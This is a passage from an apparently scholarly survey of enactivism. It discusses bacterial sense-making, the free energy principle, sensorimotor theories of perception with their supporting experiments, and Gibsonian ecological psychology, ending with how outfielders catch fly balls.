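With adaptivity in place, enactivists can define sense-making as an organism's regulation of its dealings with the world according to what is good or bad for its continued existence. They regard this as the most basic form of cognition. Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, explain it with the swimming bacterium. Sugar molecules exist whether or not anything eats them, but sugar is food only for organisms with a suitable metabolism. In this sense the bacterium "brings forth" a world that contains food, although it doesn't create the molecules. (Critics have suspected a form of idealism here, a charge that belongs with the question of whether enactivists escape the Cartesian picture.)

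Thompson and Stapleton conclude that cognition is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, and that no process inside the organism is cognitive by itself. Di Paolo compares this to being a twin, which nobody could discover by examining one baby alone. Sense-making also involves something like emotion from the start, because a bacterium approaches some things and avoids others.

If sugar attracts bacteria because it feeds them, their swimming should depend on their metabolism. The evidence is mixed. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and ignores some that it can. Di Paolo and Thompson point to other species that aren't attracted to chemicals that resemble food but can't be metabolised, even though these chemicals excite the same sensors as the food does. Blocking the metabolism of one food in these species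 stops them from swimming towards that food, but not towards others.

Matthew Egbert and colleagues built a computer model in which metabolism controls swimming directly. The simulated bacteria swam towards food and away from poisons that interfered with their metabolism, and stopped seeking food when they had plenty. The model shows that metabolism could guide behaviour as enactivists suppose, but it doesn't explain Adler's bacteria. Their attraction to useless chemicals makes more sense as a product of natural selection, since swimming towards that kind of molecule usually led their ancestors to food. An enactivist can still say that a bacterium's metabolism explains why arriving at a useless chemical is bad for it, but the explanation of why it swims there is its evolutionary history.

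### Living things and machines

Thompson argues that a living cell determines its own activity, whereas a cash machine follows rules that its designers gave it. Maturana disagreed with this distinction because, in his view, what any system does when something affects it depends on how the system is built. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music but doesn't specify it, so in that sense the recorder determines its own behaviour too.

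Thompson's contrast works better if it concerns what a system's activity achieves. A cash machine that hands out the wrong notes fails by the bank's standards, but handing out the right ones doesn't help keep the machine in existence. The bacterium's swimming does help maintain the bacterium. This is a difference of degree, since many machines maintain themselves a little, such as by cooling their own circuits, though few would fall apart within hours if they stopped doing so.

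Di Paolo and Thompson go further and argue that functionalism can't capture autonomy. Functionalists define a state by what it does, whereas precariousness is the tendency of every part to stop doing what it does. A programmer can simulate this with a rule that makes the parts decay, but the computer that runs the rule isn't decaying in the same way. A simulated bacterium isn't alive, but a functionalist could reply that a physical system built of other materials might really decay and repair itself, with parts that play the same causal roles as the parts of a cell.

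### Purposes in a candle flame

Enactivists describe organisms as having purposes and valuing things. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that this doesn't follow from closure. An organism's movement affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves, so the process forms a loop with no beginning, end or direction. Consider a bacterium swimming toward sugar. If the loop passes through both the bacterium and the water, nothing in its shape makes it the bacterium's activity directed at the sugar rather than the sugar's activity directed at the bacterium.

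Enactivists could answer that organisms respond selectively, because their bodies make only some features of the world matter to them. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, yet nobody thinks it seeks or values oxygen. The flame also has a kind of closure, because its heat vaporises the wax and the burning vapour supplies the heat. If neither closure nor selective response gives a system purposes, enactivists need to explain why the two together should.

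Adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward mention but don't discuss, distinguishes the bacterium from the flame. The flame shrinks when oxygen runs low, whereas a bacterium short of food can change course before it starves. Adaptivity also makes the circle asymmetric, because the bacterium regulates the exchange and the sugar doesn't. Whether regulation amounts to having a purpose is a harder question, since a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without wanting anything. Unlike the thermostat's regulation, the bacterium's keeps the regulator itself in existence. That is a reason to call the outcome good for the bacterium, but it doesn't follow that the outcome is good from the bacterium's point of view.

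Thompson defends that stronger claim with a separate argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas argued that because we know from our own lives what it is to have needs and to strive, we can recognise striving in other organisms. Villalobos and Ward leave open whether some argument of this kind succeeds. Jonas's argument seems convincing for dogs, whose bodies and behaviour resemble ours in many ways, but much weaker for bacteria.

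### Hutto's dilemma

The philosopher Daniel Hutto, who defends radical enactivism with Erik Myin, raises a related problem. Sense-making could mean only that organisms respond to things in ways that tend to keep them alive. Biologists can explain such responses, but we learn little about minds from them, and words such as "meaning" and "significance" add nothing to the biology. Sense-making could also mean that the bacterium takes the sugar to be food, which sounds much more like having a mind. But a creature that takes something to be food can be mistaken, so its state has content, and an account of self-production doesn't explain how a state could be true or false.

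In *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, Bogotá defends a position between these two. Sugar is significant for the bacterium because it affects the bacterium's survival, and this requires no inner description of the sugar that could be inaccurate. The position is coherent, since somebody who misses a step on the stairs has made a mistake without believing anything false about the stairs, and *E. coli* swimming towards a useless chemical might be failing in the same way. But this defence doesn't explain truth and falsity at the level of the bacterium, so enactivists must explain them somewhere else.

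### From metabolism to language

Enactivism faces what critics often call the scaling-up problem. People do arithmetic, keep promises and sometimes die for a cause, none of which looks like regulating a metabolism. Enactivists argue that new kinds of self-maintaining pattern arise on top of metabolism and bring their own norms. Habits are one example. A smoking habit persists partly because each cigarette reinforces it, even though smoking harms the body the habit depends on.

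In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo extended the idea to encounters between people. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they may both step to the same side, then both to the other. Each wants to get past, but their attempts prolong the encounter. De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that an interaction can in this way become autonomous while the people in it remain autonomous. They call it participatory sense-making when coordination between people changes how each makes sense of things, or lets them make sense of something together.

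Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart reported an example in 2009. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along the same invisible line, and felt a touch on a finger whenever their cursor met the other person's cursor, a stationary object, or a decoy that copied the other cursor's movements at a fixed distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. About 66 per cent of clicks were on the other cursor, 23 per cent on the decoy and 11 per cent on the stationary object.

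Yet for each contact, people were no more likely to click on the other cursor than on the decoy. They clicked on the cursor more because they met it more often. When the two cursors touched, both people felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting, whereas someone who turned back to a decoy found that it had moved on. Interaction thus helped the pair solve a problem that neither person could solve alone, though they also relied on their individual abilities to notice the touches, turn back and decide when to click.

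Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and De Jaegher extended the argument to language in *Linguistic Bodies* (2018). They start from acts that need two people. I can hold out a cup, but I haven't handed it to you until you take it, and either of us can get our part wrong. Communities develop shared ways of doing such things, so that an outstretched hand comes to count as a request. In conversation people alternate between speaking and listening, and each must respond to how the other takes what they say. Eventually people direct words at themselves too, as when a nervous driver mutters "slow down" in an instructor's voice. On this account people use language to regulate what they do together before they use it to describe things.

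This gives norms of correctness a plausible origin, because other people can reject what I do whether or not it threatens my survival. It explains other features of language less well. A community's rules for requests don't yet explain how people combine words into sentences they have never heard, or how a sentence about a distant star can be false even when everyone accepts it.

It is also unclear whether enactivists explain social understanding better than their rivals. *Putting Down the Revolt*, an unpublished manuscript sympathetic to enactivism, considers the false-belief test, in which a doll puts a toy away and another doll moves it while the first is out of the room. Children under four usually say that the first doll will look in the new place. Many psychologists conclude that these children can't yet attribute false beliefs. Enactivists reply that the children understand people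 well in live interaction but haven't learned to give reasons for what others do. The manuscript concludes that the evidence so far gives no reason to prefer either explanation unless one already favours the theory behind it.

### The free energy principle

Some theorists have hoped to give enactivism a more exact mathematical form by combining it with the free energy principle, Friston's generalisation of predictive processing from brains to organisms and beyond. An organism survives only while it avoids certain states, such as a body temperature of 45°C in a human being. Friston measures how improbable a state is for a given system by its surprisal:

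surprisal = −log₂ p

A state with a probability of ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. An organism can't calculate its surprisal directly. Free energy is never smaller than surprisal and is easier to calculate, so keeping free energy low keeps surprisal low. On this account, a bacterium behaves as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to make the model's predictions come true. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) wrote that "active inference is enactive inference".

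Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer rejected the merger in 2022. They argued that its supporters had confused autopoiesis with persistence, which a crystal also has. They also argued that supporters had treated a Markov blanket as if it were a cell membrane, although a bacterium builds its membrane and a blanket is a pattern of statistical independence that the modeller assumes. And some outside influences, such as radiation and heat, reach the inside of a cell without passing through anything like a sense organ.

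Their main objection concerned history. In its usual form, the principle assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which it may keep moving but the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer replied that organisms keep changing the rules by which they change. Someone who learns to drive, for example, acquires new possibilities and new ways to fail, and no fixed set of probabilities covers life both before and after. They considered this a real incompatibility because adaptivity itself involves such changes, but they thought further work might solve the problem about blankets.

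The objection is stronger for people than for bacteria. A modeller can often treat a changing rule as one more variable, just as the engine's speed in Watt's governor can be treated as a fixed parameter or as a variable in the system. A bacterium's switches between running and tumbling might well follow stable probabilities for much of its life. It is much harder to list in advance everything a person might learn to do.

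Defenders of the free energy principle have since tried to drop the assumption of a steady state. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022), a reply to a separate technical critique, conjectured that a version about whole paths through time would apply more widely than one about states. Friston and colleagues developed such a version, which describes the course a system is likely to take and doesn't require it to reach a steady state. Bogotá argues that this removes the conflict with adaptivity, and that theorists can use the principle to model autopoiesis without using it to define life.

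That division of labour seems reasonable, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to the enactivists. If the principle also applies to things that aren't alive, it can't by itself explain what makes an organism different, so closure and precariousness are still needed to explain that. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the principle reduces survival to repeating the same "most likely" pattern of activity, and that living things do more than this. According to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave sees more promise in "constraint closure". A constraint here is a structure, such as a membrane, that channels a flow of matter or energy. Constraints are closed when each depends on others in the same organism for its upkeep.

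*A Matter of Time* (2026) sees merit in both computationalism and enactivism but criticizes enactivists for leaving agency "at the level of suggestive metaphors". It starts from the biologist Howard Pattee's idea of semantic closure, in which symbols help to build the mechanisms that interpret them. For example, a bacterium's DNA specifies the proteins that read it. The paper argues that when such a loop unfolds over time, it produces a primitive form of anticipation that can guide adaptive action. Symbols would then be fundamental to life again, but they would be working parts of a cell rather than mental sentences.

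## Enactive perception: seeing as skilled exploration

Unlike enactivists who start from metabolism, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë start with human perception and make no claims about what it takes to be alive. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, in which people use practical knowledge of how their movements change what they sense.

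O'Regan and Noë object that the brain-bound view leaves a gap. Even if neuroscientists find that certain cells fire whenever somebody sees red, it is still unclear why this firing should go with seeing red rather than seeing green or hearing a bell. O'Regan and Noë think that further facts about the cells won't help, and that the answer lies in what perceivers do and what happens when they do it. They call the regular effects of movement on sensation sensorimotor contingencies. For example, when you walk towards a door, its image on your retina grows, and when you turn your eyes to the left, everything in view shifts to the right.

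### Sponges and tomatoes

The easiest case is softness, which O'Regan, Myin and Noë discuss in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness* (2005). They argue that the fingertips contain no softness detectors, and that to feel that a sponge is soft is to know, in a practical way, that it will yield if you press it. They add that we can imagine any pattern of brain activity going with a feeling of hardness, but we can't imagine pressing the sponge, finding that it yields, and feeling it as hard.

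That sounds right for softness, but the example suits the theory unusually well, because being soft is largely a matter of yielding to pressure. Colour is a harder case. O'Regan and Noë point out that a yellowish pigment over the centre of the retina absorbs some of the bluer light, and that colour-sensitive cells are sparse towards the edge. The signals from a red patch therefore change in a characteristic way as your eyes move across it. On their account, seeing red is exploring the patch while knowing how to deal with such changes. But it still seems possible to imagine the same changes accompanying an experience of green.

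The account of colour predicts that if a computer tracked your eyes and made a patch red whenever you looked straight at it and green whenever you looked away, then with enough practice the two colours should look the same to you. Nobody had done that experiment in 2001. In 2006 Aline Bompas and O'Regan tried something similar by making colours depend on the direction of people's gaze. Afterwards, the same colour looked slightly different to people depending on where they looked. This is evidence that eye movements can influence colour vision, but the effect was much smaller than making red and green look alike.

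Noë's favourite example is a tomato. You can see only its front, but Noë observes in *Précis of Action In Perception* that you also have a sense of the visual presence of its back. It looks like a whole tomato rather than a red shell. Noë calls this perceptual presence and explains it by your practical knowledge that a small movement of your head would bring more of the tomato into view.

You also know that turning round would bring the wall behind you into view, yet you don't seem to see it. O'Regan and colleagues reply that presence comes in degrees, which depend on two things. Corporality is how much a signal changes when you move your body, and alerting capacity is how readily a sudden change in the signal grabs your attention. The front of the tomato has plenty of both, and an object in the next room has neither. The back of the tomato falls in between, because you need only lean a little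 to see it.

This is a plausible description of how the tomato looks, but a brain-bound theorist can adopt it. In 2014 the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed that the brain's predictive model includes predictions about how its input would change if the body moved. On this view, the tomato looks whole because the brain has a rich set of such predictions about it. Noë's explanation then becomes part of the predictive theory that Hohwy used to argue that the mind is confined to the skull.

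### Seeing, hearing and keeping still

Neuroscientists have traditionally explained the difference between seeing and hearing by the nerves involved and the parts of the brain they reach. O'Regan and Noë explain it by differences in sensorimotor contingencies. If you blink, the image on your retina disappears, but sounds don't change. Turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. If you move towards a loudspeaker, the sound gets louder but hardly changes in pitch, while the image of the loudspeaker expands and shows more detail.

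Some contingencies, like these, depend on the sense organ, and others depend on the object. If you run your eyes along a very long straight line, the pattern on your retina stays the same, because each stretch of the line is like the next. This would be true even if the retina were crumpled or the optic nerve were scrambled. A brain could therefore pick out straight lines without first having an undistorted picture of them.

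Conscious sight takes more than knowing the contingencies. A missile homing in on a plane adjusts to the way the target shifts and grows as the missile turns and accelerates, but it doesn't consciously see the plane. A driver deep in conversation can follow the car in front without noticing that it is red. O'Regan and Noë say that the driver becomes aware of the colour by also using mastery of the contingencies in thinking, planning or talking.

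The theory would be easy to refute if it claimed that seeing requires actual movement. People can pick out a target picture from a series shown at one every 125 milliseconds, which leaves no time to move their eyes. O'Regan and Noë treat seeing without movement as an exception, and suggest that people manage it by relying on a few familiar features. In an experiment by Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan, people needed hundreds of trials to learn three unfamiliar symbols that vanished whenever their eyes moved. They often failed to recognise a symbol when it appeared half a degree away from where they had learned it.

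Noë later emphasizes knowledge, writing in *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World* (2008) that "seeing is a kind of knowledge of the sensory effects of movement". Somebody who sits perfectly still can therefore see as long as they understand what would happen if they moved. This version of the theory is much easier to defend, but it challenges the brain-bound view less, because knowledge of a movement's effects, unlike the movement itself, might well be inside the brain.

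### Counting the dimensions of space

O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The engineers can't tell which dial belongs to which sensor, but they can press buttons, watch the dials, and work out from the pattern of changes what is connected to what.

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There*, turned this idea into an algorithm that can infer some properties of the space around the body it controls, without any prior information about that body. They took the main idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who proposed that our notion of space comes from the changes we can cancel by moving. If a lamp moves to your left, for example, you can restore the original image by turning left, but if the lamp changes colour, no movement will restore it.

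The algorithm counts such changes in three steps. First the agent makes small random movements while its surroundings stay still, and the algorithm counts the independent ways in which the signals vary, m. Then the agent keeps still while the surroundings change, which gives a second number, e. Finally both change together, which gives b. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, write the formula as

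d = e + m − b

Here d is the number of independent changes that both the agent and its surroundings can produce, and that the agent can therefore cancel. The formula subtracts b because e + m counts these shared changes twice.

Suppose a light sensor and a lamp slide along parallel rails, and the sensor's signals depend only on their relative position. Then m and e are both 1. Moving both at once produces no new kind of change, so b is also 1, and d is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the sensor also has a shutter that changes the brightness of the signal, m and b rise to 2 but d stays at 1, because no movement of the lamp has the same effect as the shutter.

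Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, tried the method on a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. They scrambled the 90 sensor signals into 300 numbers, with no labels to show which signals came from an eye or a whisker. The algorithm found 14 independent kinds of change due to the body and 27 due to the lights. It then pooled the two sets, which removed the need for a third stage in which both moved, and found that 35 of the 41 changes were independent of one another. The body and the lights therefore shared 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 kinds of change. Six is correct for three-dimensional space, where a rigid object can shift in three directions and turn about three axes.

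Laflaquière and colleagues simulated a head that could only rotate, with lights that moved over a sphere around it. The correct count is 6 + 9 − 12 = 3, for the three axes of rotation. The original method got this right when no movement exceeded about a millionth of a degree, but did worse as the movements grew, because it assumes that sensation changes linearly with movement.

The number alone can mislead. A creature on a flat surface also has three rigid movements, two shifts and one turn, so a count of 3 doesn't distinguish its world from that of the rotating head. If the lamp on the rail could dim, the sensor could cancel that change by opening its shutter. The formula would then give 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, although the rail still has only one dimension.

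Even so, the algorithm shows that sensorimotor contingencies are more than a metaphor, since they contain information about space whatever code the senses use. But it doesn't show that perceiving extends beyond the brain. It works only on inputs and outputs, and Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal describe it as something a brain might do to make sense of the relation between them.

### Kittens and goggles

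In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on whether animals have to move to learn to see. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a striped drum, where one kitten walked about in a harness and a system of bars carried the other around in a small gondola. Both had much the same changing view. In the main group of eight pairs, the walkers later chose the shallow side of an apparent cliff on all 12 trials, while the riders chose it only about half the time. The riders also failed to stretch out their paws as they approached a surface. After two days of running freely in a lit room, the riders behaved normally.

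Enactivists often cite the kittens as evidence that perceiving depends on knowing the effects of one's own movements. But all of these tests required the kitten to act on what it saw. The riders may have seen the drop but not learned to use their eyes to guide their legs. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that couldn't walk around did learn to avoid the deep side if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing round a track. Perhaps the riders in the gondola failed because they had paid too little attention to what they saw.

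Goggles that reverse left and right disturb the contingencies of someone who can already see. Noë reports that wearers describe objects that bulge and break up and a scene that swirls as they move, rather than a simple mirror image. He points out that the goggles destroy no information, and argues that vision breaks down because eye and head movements no longer have their familiar effects. Seth's theory would also predict this breakdown, since the brain's predictions about those effects would be wrong.

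The way people adapt to distorting goggles is harder to explain if vision depends on a single inner picture. O'Regan and Noë describe Ivo Kohler's experiments, in which volunteers wore such goggles for weeks. After 18 days in reversing goggles, one man saw the traffic on the correct side of the street but still saw the number plates in mirror writing. Someone in goggles that turned the world upside down saw a candle flip upright when it was lit. Skills such as reading and judging where a car is might well adapt separately, but it is hard to see how a single picture could turn round in parts.

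These reports may reflect what people can do more than how things look to them. In 1999 David Linden and colleagues had four people wear inverting goggles for six to ten days. The wearers soon learned to get around and handle objects, but none came to see the world as upright.

### What people fail to see

People often fail to notice when a large part of a scene changes, though they should notice if seeing meant having a detailed picture in the head. In experiments on change blindness, O'Regan, Ronald Rensink and others showed people a photograph in which a large object kept moving, changing colour or disappearing. A brief flicker over the whole picture, or a few splashes like mud on a windscreen, masked the moment of change. Many people took a long time to find the change, and some missed it while looking straight at it. In a related study of eight experienced pilots in a flight simulator,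 two failed to see a large aircraft on the runway and landed through it.

O'Regan and Noë conclude that the world serves as an outside memory. People seem to see every detail because they can look at any detail they like, much as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever you check. Jeremy Wolfe's visual search experiments fit this idea. People searched an unchanging display for different targets, up to 350 times in a row, and got no faster.

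But people can store two views of a scene and still fail to compare them. In 2004 Stephen Mitroff, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin found that people who missed a change could often pick out both the old and the new object afterwards. Change blindness is good evidence against a complete, constantly updated inner picture, but it does little to rule out sketchier inner representations, which most computationalists would accept.

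Noë compares a detailed scene to a file on a remote server, which you can open whenever you want. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy*, finds this plausible but replies that an experience you could have isn't one you are having now. Noë answers that experience is like this "all the way in", since even a patch of shirt you are looking at has details you haven't yet examined. Clark is unsure what this shows, since it may mean only that seeing takes time, as processes in the brain can too.

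### Seeing with the skin and feeling north

If contingencies distinguish the senses, it should be possible to see through the skin. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that used 400 vibrators to turn the picture from a television camera into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's back. O'Regan and Noë report that people generally couldn't identify objects while the camera was fixed. Once they could move it themselves, they learned to recognise objects and began to perceive them as in front of them rather than on their skin. When somebody zoomed the camera in without warning, one trained user threw up his arms and jerked his head back, although the vibrations were on his back. People who had learned with the vibrators on their back could also switch easily to their forehead.

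This is the best evidence for the theory, because much of the users' behaviour resembled that of sighted people even though the device stimulated nerves for touch. It is less certain that their experience resembled sight. Users could still feel the vibrations if they attended to them, and they were disappointed by how little they felt when shown pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë think the users did see, though poorly and without colour. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray suggested in 2012 that using such a device is more like reading. A practised reader attends to the story rather than the letters, but we don't consider reading about a sunset a kind of seeing. There is also a simpler explanation for why moving the camera helps, which is that a moving camera supplies more information than a fixed one.

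Peter König and colleagues tried to give people a sense they don't normally have. In 2005 they described a belt lined with vibrators, where only the vibrator nearest to magnetic north buzzed. As the wearer turned, the buzzing moved round the waist. Four people wore the belt for six weeks. Two said that their experience of space had changed qualitatively, while the other two mainly noticed the buzzing. In 2023 König's group reported a larger study, in which 27 people trained with a belt for six weeks and then explored a virtual town for two and a half hours. They learned directions and distances in the town more accurately than 26 people who had no belt.

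The larger study shows that people can benefit from a new contingency, but not that they acquired a new kind of sensation. It tested their knowledge of the town, which six weeks of paying attention to directions could also have improved. The reports of changed experience still come from small groups of volunteers who knew what the belt was for.

### Rewired brains

Susan Hurley and Noë argued in 2003 that evidence from the brain supports the theory. When an area of cortex begins to receive input from an unusual source, the resulting experience sometimes fits the new source, which they called deference, and sometimes fits the area's original function, which they called dominance. They asked what determines which one occurs.

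Braille readers who have been blind since early childhood are a case of deference. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read with their fingers, and magnetic pulses to it distort what they feel, yet they experience touch rather than flashes of light. Surgeons have produced something similar in newborn ferrets by redirecting nerves from the eye towards the auditory cortex on one side of the brain. Mriganka Sur's group trained such ferrets, through the normal side of the brain, to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light reached only the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for lights.

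Hurley and Noë's example of dominance is that some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. The usual explanation was that signals from the face had spread into the cortex that once served the hand. Hurley and Noë proposed that a cortical area defers to its new input when that input becomes part of a working loop of movement and sensation. Braille readers can explore the page with their fingers and the ferrets can look around, but people who have lost an arm cannot explore anything with the missing hand.

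Half of the evidence for this ingenious proposal now looks doubtful, because Schone and colleagues' scans before and after amputation showed no such takeover by the face. The ferret results also have another possible explanation. Sur's group found that the rewired auditory cortex had developed groups of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as in normal visual cortex. The area may therefore support vision because its internal organisation has changed, and the loop may only have caused that change.

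### Training the brain

Block and Clark press this point against the whole theory. Movement and feedback may be necessary to tune the brain, but once it is tuned, its activity might be enough for the experience, just as a piano needs a tuner before the concert but not during it. Clark argues that the evidence from tactile vision does not rule this out. The same reply applies to the kitten and compass belt experiments, because they are also about learning.

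Hurley replied that even if brain activity is enough for an experience of something looming towards you, we still want to know why that activity goes with looming. Ordinary sight and tactile vision may involve different parts of the brain, so looking at the brain alone won't show what they have in common. Both share a pattern that runs through brain, body and world, in which moving towards a thing makes its image expand. Hurley and Noë add that learning about this pattern gives us an "aha" reaction, because it makes sense that such a pattern should feel like seeing rather than hearing.

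Clark accepts that the explanation may have to mention the world, but denies that the machinery of experience must therefore extend into it. Many philosophers who believe in inner representations say that a brain state represents tigers because of its relation to tigers, but don't conclude that tigers are part of the state. As for the "aha", a good theory of the brain could also explain why somebody ducks and reports that a ball is looming. Neither theory explains why seeing has the particular feel it does, as Hurley and Noë admit.

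Clark has the stronger argument here. Hurley gives a good reason to study more than the brain, but her answer is about what explains an experience, not where it takes place. Noë also argues that a momentary duplicate of your brain would have no experience, but this argument depends on what one thinks about brains without bodies.

### What kind of knowledge?

Daniel Hutto criticized the theory from the opposite side in 2005. O'Regan and Noë had promised to explain perception without inner representations, but their explanation relied on knowledge, and knowledge normally has content. If I know that the sponge will yield, I take something to be the case, and I could be wrong about it.

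O'Regan and Noë had said that this knowledge is practical. Few people could describe how the image of a curved surface changes as their eyes move over it, just as few cyclists could state the laws of balance. But O'Regan and Noë also wrote that the brain extracts the laws governing such changes in the image, that these laws code shape, and that the brain registers when new glasses violate them. This sounds like a brain with expectations that can be false. Noë's later writing makes the problem worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Enactivism* quotes him as saying, in 2004, that sensation has "genuine representational content" only if the perceiver uses sensorimotor knowledge.

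Hutto's remedy is to treat perception as a skill that doesn't depend on knowledge. On this view, a perceiver responds differently to soft and hard things because of a history of handling them, and no inner description of softness is involved. Erik Myin, who had co-written the paper about the sponge, worked with Hutto to develop this view into radical enactivism.

Noë replied in 2021 by giving up the claim that his account could do without content. He maintained that perceptual experience makes claims about how things are, and said that the task is "to rethink what representation, content, and the other notions are or could be". For him, seeing is a way of getting hold of the thing itself, and an attempt to see can fail just as an attempt to grasp can. This allows for error without an inner picture, but it doesn't explain the perceiver's knowledge of, for example, how a tomato would look from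 the left. If that knowledge is a state of the perceiver that can be right or wrong about the tomato, it meets the ordinary definition of a representation. Noë needs to say what else it could be, and so far he has described that as work to be done.

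## Skilled action without inner content: ecological psychology and radical enactivism

Noë still attributes some knowledge to perceivers, but James Gibson thought they need far less of it, because the light around a moving animal already contains most of the information the animal needs. His approach, ecological psychology, is older than enactivism and gives radical enactivists some of their best examples of skills that seem to need no inner description of the world.

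### Information in the light

Gibson started with the light that reaches a place from every direction, which he called the ambient optic array. He objected to starting with a single image on the retina. As an animal moves, most of the array changes, but some relations within it stay the same, which he called invariants. On flat ground, for example, the horizon is level with your eyes, so it crosses any taller object at your eye height. If your eyes are 1.6 metres up and the horizon crosses a tree a quarter of the way to the top, the tree is 6.4 metres tall. The fraction is the same whether the tree is 20 metres away or 200. The puzzle about small near discs and large distant ones therefore doesn't arise for things that stand on level ground.

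Changes in the array can be just as informative. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee considered an object of width s approaching at a steady speed v from a distance z. Its angular size θ is about s/z, which grows at a rate of sv/z². Dividing the size by its rate of growth gives

θ ÷ (dθ/dt) = z/v

which is the time left before the object arrives. If a car takes up 2 degrees of your view and is growing by 1 degree a second, it will reach you in about two seconds. You don't have to know how big it is, how far away it is or how fast it is moving.

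According to Gibson, animals mainly perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer them. The surface of a pond offers support to a water strider but not to a dog. In 1984 William Warren showed short and tall people pictures of stairs and asked which ones they could climb without using their hands. The tall people accepted higher steps, but the limit for both groups was about 88 per cent of their leg length. This suggests that people see steps in proportion to their own bodies.

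The vision scientist David Marr replied in 1982 that detecting an invariant is a hard information-processing problem, and that Gibson had greatly underestimated it. Marr was right about the difficulty, but a brain that detects how fast the car's image is growing doesn't have to work out the car's size, distance or speed. Gibson's analysis can therefore change what the brain has to do, even if much work remains.

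### Catching a fly ball

Ecological psychologists often illustrate their approach with a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball. In the 1980s Bror Saxberg proposed that fielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, simulate its flight internally, and run to the predicted landing point. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman had already described a way to catch the ball without predicting where it will land.

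Suppose that a ball comes straight towards a catcher who is standing exactly where it will land. Ignore air resistance, and measure height from the level of the catcher's eyes. If the whole flight lasts T seconds, the ball's height after t seconds is

y = ½gt(T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ball's horizontal speed v is constant, so its distance from the catcher is

x = v(T − t)

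The tangent of the elevation angle γ, at which the catcher looks up at the ball, is the height divided by the distance. The term T − t cancels out:

tan γ = y/x = gt/(2v)

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate until the catch, even while the ball is falling. It behaves differently for a catcher who stands anywhere else along the line of flight. These are its values for a ball that travels 80 metres in 4 seconds, with g rounded to 10 metres per second per second:

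| Time since the hit | Catcher at the landing point | Catcher 20 metres too far forward | Catcher 20 metres too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 seconds | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 seconds | 0.75 | ball directly overhead | 0.38 |

The tangent's rise speeds up if the catcher is too far forward and slows down if they are too far back, so the catcher can tell from this change which way to run.

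A catcher who runs so that tan γ rises at a constant rate will meet the ball. If tan γ = ct throughout the flight, for some constant c, the distance between catcher and ball is always y/(ct). When the ball comes down to eye level, y is zero, so the distance is zero too. The catcher who starts 20 metres too far back can keep the tangent rising by 0.2 a second by running forwards at a steady 5 metres a second, and will arrive when the ball does. The catcher doesn't have to calculate a landing point, and if a gust of wind shifts the ball, the tangent will start to rise faster or more slowly and the catcher can correct for it. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

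McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted that fielders use acceleration cancellation, because people are poor at judging acceleration by eye. They proposed that fielders run so that the ball appears to climb in a straight line against the background. Any acceleration then shows up as a curve, which people notice easily. The researchers filmed two students catching balls launched from about 50 metres away. Of the 28 running paths in their main analysis, 71 per cent curved and 75 per cent varied in speed, as the straight-line rule predicts. Only 3 per cent showed the constant speed they expected from acceleration cancellation.

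Both rules lead to successful catches along similar paths, so Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren compared them in 2009 using simulated balls, some of which followed physically impossible trajectories. Twelve college baseball and softball players chased the balls while wearing virtual-reality headsets (Brown University, 2010). The players moved as they would if they were cancelling the acceleration. This counts against the straight-line rule and against the idea that fielders predict the landing point once and then run to it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising a prediction as they run.

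### A fielder that predicts

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a fielder of that kind. It has an internal model of how balls fly, and it keeps estimates of the ball's position and its own, along with their uncertainty. At every step it chooses the leg and eye movements that should bring it to the ball with the least effort and uncertainty. In a test with a ball that flew 15 metres in three seconds and landed about 6 metres from where the fielder started, the fielder ran along a curve that satisfied Chapman's rule, the straight-line rule and two others. Yet Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) point out in *Computational elements of natural vision* that the model neither measures nor represents the angles in those rules.

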